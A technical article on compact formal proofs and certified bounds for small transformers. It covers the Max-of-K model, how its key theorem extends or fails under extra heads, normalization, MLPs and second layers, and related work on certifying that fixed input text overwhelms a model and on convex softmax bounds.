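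A Chernoff bound is a theorem, so the resulting accuracy is still proven with certainty, but the bound loses information about individual groups of sequences. The cubic proof lists groups on which the model never errs, and these can be reweighted for a different distribution of inputs. The product formula needs independent tokens with known probabilities, so a change in the distribution requires a new calculation, and the bound doesn't apply at all if someone chooses sequences to make the model fail. The cubic proof is also of limited use in that case, because the obvious sequences to choose are near ties, which are probably most of what it leaves unproven. Gross and colleagues warn that their bound may be poor for inputs far from the uniform distribution.

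Ordinary testing gives a higher figure for average accuracy alone than the cubic or sub-cubic proof. If a model makes 8 errors on 10,000 random sequences, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its accuracy is at least 99.85 percent. At K = 20, running 10,000 sequences takes roughly 3.5 billion operations. That is six or seven times as many as the cubic proof takes, or about 5,000 times as many if we use Gross and colleagues' higher count of operations per sequence. The computation grows only in proportion to sequence length. However, about one such claim in twenty may be false, and the test doesn't explain why the model succeeds. Topos Institute lists sampling as a possible way to handle the parts of a model that look like noise, along with fine-tuning the model and heuristic arguments. Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing the worst case with heuristic estimates for the typical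 case, which would give up formal proof for those parts.

PAC-Bayes bounds, another kind of probabilistic guarantee, limit how much worse a learned model can do on new inputs than on its training data, with high probability over the choice of that data. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives such a bound for transformers. It also examines trained models of just over 1,000 parameters, but presents those experiments as illustrations, not as a numerical check of the bound. Gross and colleagues distinguish their work from this approach because PAC-Bayes results describe what a training procedure tends to produce, while a compact proof is about one particular set of weights.

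The worst case still matters when small changes to an input can alter what a mechanism does. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a transformer with two attention heads that is perfectly accurate on an induction task, in which the model has to continue a pattern from earlier in the sequence. One head's attention shifts to follow a repeated token when the input changes. This head has the smaller gradient, so it seems to matter less, but removing it makes the model less accurate on adversarial inputs than removing the other head would. A bound on the attention over all nearby inputs reveals this problem, which tests on the original inputs miss.

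## Does the argument hold for other transformers, and what do other proofs use instead?

The Max-of-K model lacks several parts that most transformers have, including MLPs and layer normalization, which Gross and colleagues left to later work. Theorem 7 doesn't depend on the task or on trained weights, so we can add the missing parts one at a time and check whether it still holds. Their paper doesn't do this, but each case takes only a little algebra.

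### What the theorem needs

The theorem relies on four properties of the model:

- The sequence score comes from a single softmax average.
- The attention score of a position is the sum of a token part and a position part.
- The query token is fixed, so a given token has the same attention score whatever the other tokens are.
- The logit difference is a linear function of the average.

The first three are enough for a more general statement about the whole vector that attention outputs. Leave aside what the positions themselves add to this vector. Let $h_t$ be the output when token $t$ stands in every free position, and let $p_t$ again be the total of $e^{b_i}$ over the free positions that hold $t$. The output on a mixed sequence is then

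$$h = \sum_t \lambda_t h_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{p_t}{f} \cdot \frac{d + f u_t}{d + \sum_r p_r u_r}.$$

The weights $\lambda_t$ are nonnegative and sum to one, so attention's output on a mixed sequence is a weighted average of its outputs on the pure sequences. For the invented tokens x and y in two free positions, the weights are 0.389 and 0.611, so the output is 0.389 × (−9.65) + 0.611 × (−5.50) = −7.11, as found earlier.

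Theorem 7 follows because a linear function of a weighted average lies between its values at the vectors being averaged. Later steps don't break the argument if the vectors on which the model answers correctly form a convex set, because correct answers on the pure sequences then guarantee correct answers on every mixture.

The same reasoning also covers log-loss, the usual training loss. Log-loss is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of the logit differences (including the right answer's own difference, which is zero). This function is convex in the logits, so the loss on a mixture is never above the largest loss on its pure sequences. Gross and colleagues expect the cubic proof to need little change for log-loss. The sub-cubic proof would also need a loss bound for the sequences it now counts as wrong.

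Splitting the attention score into a token part and a position part also limits which orders of the tokens we need to check. Suppose we know which tokens fill the free positions but not their order, and let $s^*$ be the highest score over all orders. In the sum from the short proof of Theorem 7, each position contributes $e^{b_i}$ times the harm $u_t(v_t - s^*)$ of its token. This sum is largest when the most harmful tokens take the positions with the highest $b_i$. Equal tokens are therefore adjacent when we rank the positions by $b_i$. Gross and colleagues prove this as Theorem 4 by swapping tokens. With copies of the maximum and one other token, we need to check only two orders, instead of the 92,378 in the earlier example of length 20.

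### Other retrieval tasks

Gross and colleagues say, without an argument, that their theorems apply in general to element-retrieval tasks, in which the correct answer is one of the tokens in the sequence. Whether the theorems apply depends on whether we can fix a few tokens so that the correct answer stays the same however we fill the other positions with tokens from some set $S$.

If the task is to find the smallest number in the sequence, $S$ contains the numbers above it. If the task is to find the number in the first position, $S$ can be the whole vocabulary. The argument also works for a lookup if each token stands for a key-value pair and the query token names a key. The matching pair is then fixed, and $S$ contains the pairs with other keys.

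Some tasks require tests over more distinct tokens. To retrieve the second-largest number, we must also fix the largest, so the tests run over four tokens instead of three. With a vocabulary of 64, there are up to 64<sup>4</sup> combinations, which is as many as there are sequences of length 4 but far fewer than the 64<sup>20</sup> sequences of length 20. For the median, some free positions must hold smaller numbers and others larger ones. The short proof still applies to each group of positions separately, so the worst sequence repeats one token below the median and another above it.

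The method fails when the task is to find the most frequent number. Suppose the number 7 occurs twice and three positions are free. If those positions hold 1, 2 and 3, the right answer is 7. But if all three hold 3, the right answer is 3, so testing the model on that pure sequence doesn't tell us whether it would choose 7 on the mixture. The claim is true of many retrieval tasks, but not all.

### Two attention heads

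Most transformers have several attention heads in each layer and add up their effects on the logits. The theorem can fail with just two heads. For example, suppose two free positions can each hold x or y, and the fixed positions get almost no attention. In head 1, x and y have exponentiated scores of 1 and 9 and values of 0 and 1. In head 2, the exponentiated scores are 9 and 1, and the values are 0 and −1.

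| Tokens in the two positions | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x, y | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| y, y | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If the direct path adds −0.5, the model is right on both pure sequences, with a logit difference of −0.5, but wrong on the mixture, where the difference is +0.3.

Theorem 7 still holds for each head separately. But head 1 averages its two pure outputs with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, while head 2 averages its own with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. In the mixture, y therefore gets most of the attention in head 1, where it does harm, and little in head 2, where it would help.

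A simple repair is to find the worst pure sequence for each head separately and add up the results. Here this gives 1 + 0 = 1, or +0.5 after including the direct path. The bound is valid but combines y in one head with x in the other.

A tighter repair allows more distinct tokens. If the position scores are zero, or the same in every head, the worst blend for a layer with H heads needs at most H distinct tokens in the free positions. This follows from holding the scores of all heads but one at their values in any worst blend, which gives H − 1 linear equations in the amounts $p_t$. Requiring the amounts to add up to $f$ gives one more. The remaining head's score is a ratio of linear functions of the amounts, so under these H equations it is highest at a corner of the allowed region, where at most H amounts are nonzero.

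For one head, this is Theorem 7. For two heads, the program would go through pairs of tokens and find the worst proportion for each pair. In the example, the worst proportion is half and half, so the bound is exactly 0.8. A vocabulary of 64 tokens has 2,016 pairs, which is manageable. But twelve heads, as in the text models that Elhage and colleagues examined, would require checking over three trillion sets of twelve tokens from the same vocabulary.

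Reading the answer from several positions causes the same difficulty, because each position has its own query and therefore its own softmax average.

### Normalization and positions before attention

Transformers often apply layer normalization to the vector at each position before attention. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by the entries' spread. If the vector is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, the spread depends on both together, so the attention score no longer splits into a token part and a position part. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many language models use instead of position vectors, also prevents this split. It rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the position, so a position can raise the score of one token and lower that of another.

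Either change can make a mixture worse than every pure sequence. As before, let the maximum have a value of −10 and an exponentiated score of 10, and let y and z have values of 2 and −1. Suppose the exponentiated scores of y and z are 3 and 1 in the first free position but 1 and 5 in the second.

| First free position | Second free position | Sequence score |
|---|---|---|
| y | y | −6.57 |
| z | z | −6.63 |
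| z | y | −8.25 |
| y | z | −5.50 |

If the direct path adds 6, the model is right on both pure sequences and wrong on y followed by z.

The search remains easy, though, because tokens in different positions still interact only through the shared softmax denominator. Let $u_{i,t}$ and $v_{i,t}$ be the exponentiated score and the value of token $t$ in position $i$, and let $D$ be the direct path's contribution. For a given wrong answer, the logit difference is negative for every filling from $S$ exactly when

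$$\sum_{i \in F} u_{i,t_i}\,(v_{i,t_i} + D) + \sum_{i \notin F} \max_{t \in S}\, u_{i,t}\,(v_{i,t} + D) < 0.$$

The program picks the worst token for each position separately, so one pass over the positions and tokens is enough. In the example, the maximum contributes 10 × (−10 + 6) = −40. The worst token in the first position is y, which contributes 24, and the worst in the second is z, which contributes 25. The total is +9, so the test correctly reports an error.

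This test can also include each position's own contribution to the output, which the cubic proof has to replace with its largest value. But then pure sequences no longer describe the worst case, and the tables of scores and values need an entry for every pair of a position and a token.

### Normalization and MLPs after attention

Many transformers normalize once more just before the unembedding. Without a bias, this step doesn't break the argument, because subtracting the average is linear and dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. RMSNorm, a simpler and widely used version, skips the subtraction and has no bias.

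A bias adds a constant $k$ to the logit difference after the division. Let $L(h)$ be the difference before the division and $\sigma(h)$ the spread of the vector. The model prefers the right answer when

$$L(h) + k\,\sigma(h) < 0.$$

The spread is a convex function of $h$. If $k$ is zero or positive, so that the bias favours the wrong answer, the left side is convex and testing the pure sequences is still enough. If the bias favours the right answer, testing them may not be enough, because a mixture can score higher than either pure sequence. Suppose attention outputs (0.6, 0.8) for x and (0.6, −0.8) for y, where the first coordinate pushes towards the wrong answer and the normalization divides by the length of the vector. Both vectors have length 1, so normalization leaves them unchanged, and with $k = -0.8$ both pure sequences score 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. An equal mixture gives (0.6, 0), which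 normalizes to (1, 0) and scores 1 − 0.8 = +0.2.

A bias that favours 50 over 30 helps when 50 is the right answer and hurts when 30 is. So unless the bias is the same for all answers, the pure tests are not enough for some pairs of right and wrong answers.

An MLP after attention behaves similarly. Its neurons usually apply a function such as ReLU, which is convex and replaces negative inputs with zero. If a ReLU neuron pushes towards the wrong answer, the logit difference remains convex and the pure tests remain valid, but a neuron that pushes towards the right answer can invalidate them. For example, attention might output +1 for x and −1 for y, and two neurons might together subtract the absolute value of this output from a logit difference of +0.5. Both pure sequences then have a logit difference of −0.5, but an equal mixture has +0.5 because the neurons receive zero.

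Not every such neuron matters. The input to a neuron is a linear function of $h$, so on a mixture it lies between its values on the pure sequences. A neuron that is active on all the pure sequences, or inactive on all of them, therefore acts linearly on the whole group. The proof needs an allowance only for those that switch. When such a neuron favours the right answer, it can replace the neuron's output by its input or by zero. Neither is ever larger than the true output, and both are linear, so the corner argument applies again with some loss. (If there is also a normalization between the attention and the MLP, its spread must be bounded as well.)

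Some architectures run the MLP in parallel with attention, on the same input. At the last position this input contains only the query token and its position, so the MLP adds a constant for a fixed query token, as the direct path does.

### A second layer

In a two-layer transformer, the vectors entering the second softmax contain information from other positions. A token's score and value then depend on other tokens, and the query vector depends on the whole sequence even when the query token is fixed. The assumptions behind Theorem 7 therefore no longer hold, including the independence of positions, which still held with RoPE and layer normalization.

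Suppose a first-layer head records the previous token at each position. A second-layer head can then attend to a y only if it follows an x, and push towards a wrong answer when it finds one. If two adjacent positions are free, filling both with x or both with y never triggers this second head, but filling them with x and then y does. Elhage and colleagues found that trained two-layer models combine heads in this way to continue patterns from earlier in the text.

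A proof for such a model could still use the weighted-average property and monotonicity within each layer. It would first have to bound the first layer's outputs and then let the second layer's inputs vary anywhere within those bounds, even in combinations that no input sequence produces.

### Proving that fixed text overwhelms the rest

A proof can also bound how much any change of tokens could alter the output, without searching for the worst sequence. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) uses this approach to prove that a fixed text can stop a transformer's output from depending on other text. The paper considers inputs that start with a fixed string, continue with free tokens and end with a fixed query token. The fixed string overwhelms the model if the model outputs the same next token for every free string up to a given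 length. An overwhelmed model can't compute anything that depends on the free string, such as whether that string contains an even number of some symbol.

Their algorithm compares the worst-case deviation with the peak-to-peak difference. The worst-case deviation is the most any single logit can differ between two inputs with the same fixed tokens. The peak-to-peak difference is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits on one sample input. If the deviation is less than half this gap, the top logit stays highest even if it falls by the full deviation and another logit rises by the same amount. One run of the model and one bound therefore cover all the free strings. The algorithm doesn't require the correct answer as an input.

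To bound the deviation, the algorithm computes the lowest and highest attention score, $\ell_i^{\min}$ and $\ell_i^{\max}$, that each position could have. The free positions together then get at most this share of the attention:

$$\beta_{\text{free}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{free}} e^{\ell_i^{\max}}}{\sum_{\text{fixed}} e^{\ell_i^{\min}} + \sum_{\text{free}} e^{\ell_i^{\max}}}.$$

The sub-cubic proof uses monotonicity in the same way. Stambler and colleagues then multiply the share by twice the largest entry in any token's value vector and add a similar term for the change in the fixed tokens' share. The attention may come from one token and the value from another, as in the sub-cubic proof.

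The invented tokens show how loose the formula can be. With two free positions, the real sequence scores run from −9.65 to −5.50, a range of 4.15, but the formula allows a change of 17.6 when applied directly to the sequence score. If nothing else contributes to the logits, the model never changes its answer here, yet the algorithm would return "inconclusive" because 17.6 exceeds even the largest margin, 9.65. The algorithm does better when the fixed text is long enough that the free tokens get only a tiny share of the attention.

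The architecture is closer to a practical language model than the Max-of-K model. It has one layer with RoPE, a parallel MLP and normalization, and may have several heads. According to the formal definition, the normalization averages each coordinate over all positions in the sequence, whereas ordinary layer normalization averages over the coordinates at one position. Free tokens can therefore change the vectors of the fixed tokens, including the query token, and the proof has to bound this effect too.

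The printed proof has two gaps here. It assumes that the fixed tokens' attention weights all rise or fall together, but under this normalization the free tokens can also shift attention from one fixed token to another. The main lemma also multiplies the change in the fixed tokens' vectors by the free tokens' share of attention, whereas the derivation in the appendix uses the fixed tokens' share. Neither problem would arise with ordinary layer normalization, because the fixed tokens' vectors would be constant.

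Stambler and colleagues ran their experiments on a narrower version of the problem, in which the free string may be any reordering of one given text. Reordering doesn't change the averages over positions, so the normalization is constant and these two gaps don't matter. (A third slip does carry over. The term for the fixed tokens omits the value matrix, which the derivation requires. The paper alone doesn't settle whether the code omits it too.)

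For this version, Stambler and colleagues bound the free tokens' total exponentiated score with a linear program that assigns each token to a position. They present the result as a bound, and the program does allow fractional assignments, such as a token split evenly between two positions. But by a theorem of Birkhoff, the corners of such a program are whole assignments, so the linear program gives the exact extreme. For a single head, we could also put the terms $u_{i,t}(v_{i,t} + D)$ into the same program, which would give an exact test of whether any reordering makes a given wrong answer win.

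The model had a width of 512 and was trained on news articles. The free text was an excerpt from *Hamlet* or *The Old Man and the Sea*. The fixed string was up to 500 tokens long and consisted of random characters, news sentences or the repeated phrase "what is it". The words of the *Hamlet* excerpt can be arranged in at least 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> ways. The algorithm certified some of these inputs as overwhelmed. Its bound on the deviation generally fell as the fixed string got longer, with sharp drops at around 180 and 350 tokens, but it fell steadily only for the repeated phrase.

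A certificate covers only the next token, so Stambler and colleagues let the model continue writing and added each new token to the fixed string. The model stayed provably overwhelmed with the *Hamlet* excerpt and a repeated or random fixed string, but the proof stopped working after a few tokens with the longer excerpt and news sentences.

They also prove a result for models without position encoding, where the fixed part of the input repeats a single token. As the free tokens' share of the input shrinks to zero, the output eventually stops depending on them, provided the model scores one answer clearly above the rest when the input contains only the repeated token.

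For deeper models, one could multiply the deviation at each layer by the most the next layer can amplify a change. Stambler and colleagues say the resulting bounds are too loose to be useful. Their result for arbitrary free strings is therefore proved only for one layer, and their experiments don't test it.

### Convex bounds for an optimizer

Verifiers for general neural networks can't assume that the worst case has a special form. Wei and colleagues point out that finding the worst case exactly is NP-complete even for networks made of linear steps and ReLUs, so no known method is fast in all cases. Verifiers therefore usually replace each nonlinear step with simpler upper and lower bounds and solve the resulting problem with an optimizer.

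Wei and colleagues assume that each attention score lies in a known interval and use these intervals to build concave upper bounds and convex lower bounds on softmax. One upper bound uses the same form of the attention weight as the monotonicity argument, $\alpha_i = 1/q$ with $q = 1 + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{z_j - z_i}$.

The curve $1/q$ bends upwards, so the straight line between its two end points lies above it. If the weight can range from $\alpha_{\min}$ to $\alpha_{\max}$, this line gives

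$$\alpha_i \;\le\; \alpha_{\min} + \alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min}\,\alpha_{\max}\, q.$$

Since $q$ is convex in the scores, subtracting a positive multiple of it gives the required concave bound. Taking the logarithm of the weight and then using the convexity of log-sum-exp gives a second pair of bounds.

Suppose the scores of two positions can differ by up to 2 in either direction. The weight of the first can then be anything from 0.12 to 0.88, and it is 0.5 when the scores are equal. To show how tight the bounds are, the table gives the range of weights that each pair of formulas allows when the scores are equal.

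| Bounds on the weight at equal scores | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier linear bounds | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Bounds from $1/q$ | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Bounds from log-sum-exp | 0.32 | 0.67 |

Wei and colleagues prove that their bounds from $1/q$ are always at least as tight as the linear ones, and that the upper bound from log-sum-exp is at least as tight as the one from $1/q$. In their numerical tests with more than two scores, the log-sum-exp upper bound was about twice as tight as the $1/q$ one. The log-sum-exp lower bound was tighter by a factor of three or more in some settings, but it was not tighter in every instance.

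Even the best of these bounds allows weights that softmax doesn't produce, whereas Theorem 7 gives the exact worst sequence score. The bounds lose more accuracy if they describe the tokens only by intervals, because intervals don't keep each token's value paired with its attention score. The optimizer must also run again for each new region of inputs.

In return, convex bounds work in networks where Theorem 7 fails. The optimizer can combine the bounds for several heads with bounds for MLPs and further layers, and the inputs can vary continuously. Such verifiers usually check small changes around one input, so the intervals are narrow and the bounds lose little precision at each step. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* likewise bounds attention over nearby inputs. A proof about all sequences would start with much wider intervals.

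### Compact proofs for arithmetic tasks

Gross and colleagues said they would next extend compact proofs to one-layer transformers with a ReLU MLP, trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). The pure-sequence argument can't shorten a proof for this task. The argument requires a position that can hold many different tokens without changing the right answer, but changing either of the two numbers always changes it. The same is true of the other group operations that researchers have used as test cases.

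A shorter proof for these models has to use structure in the rest of the computation, such as a regular pattern in how the MLP combines the two numbers. The proof then depends on a correct account of the mechanism, which may be hard to obtain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Wu and co-authors (2024), who observed that two published explanations of the same model, trained on a group operation, both looked valid but contradicted each other.
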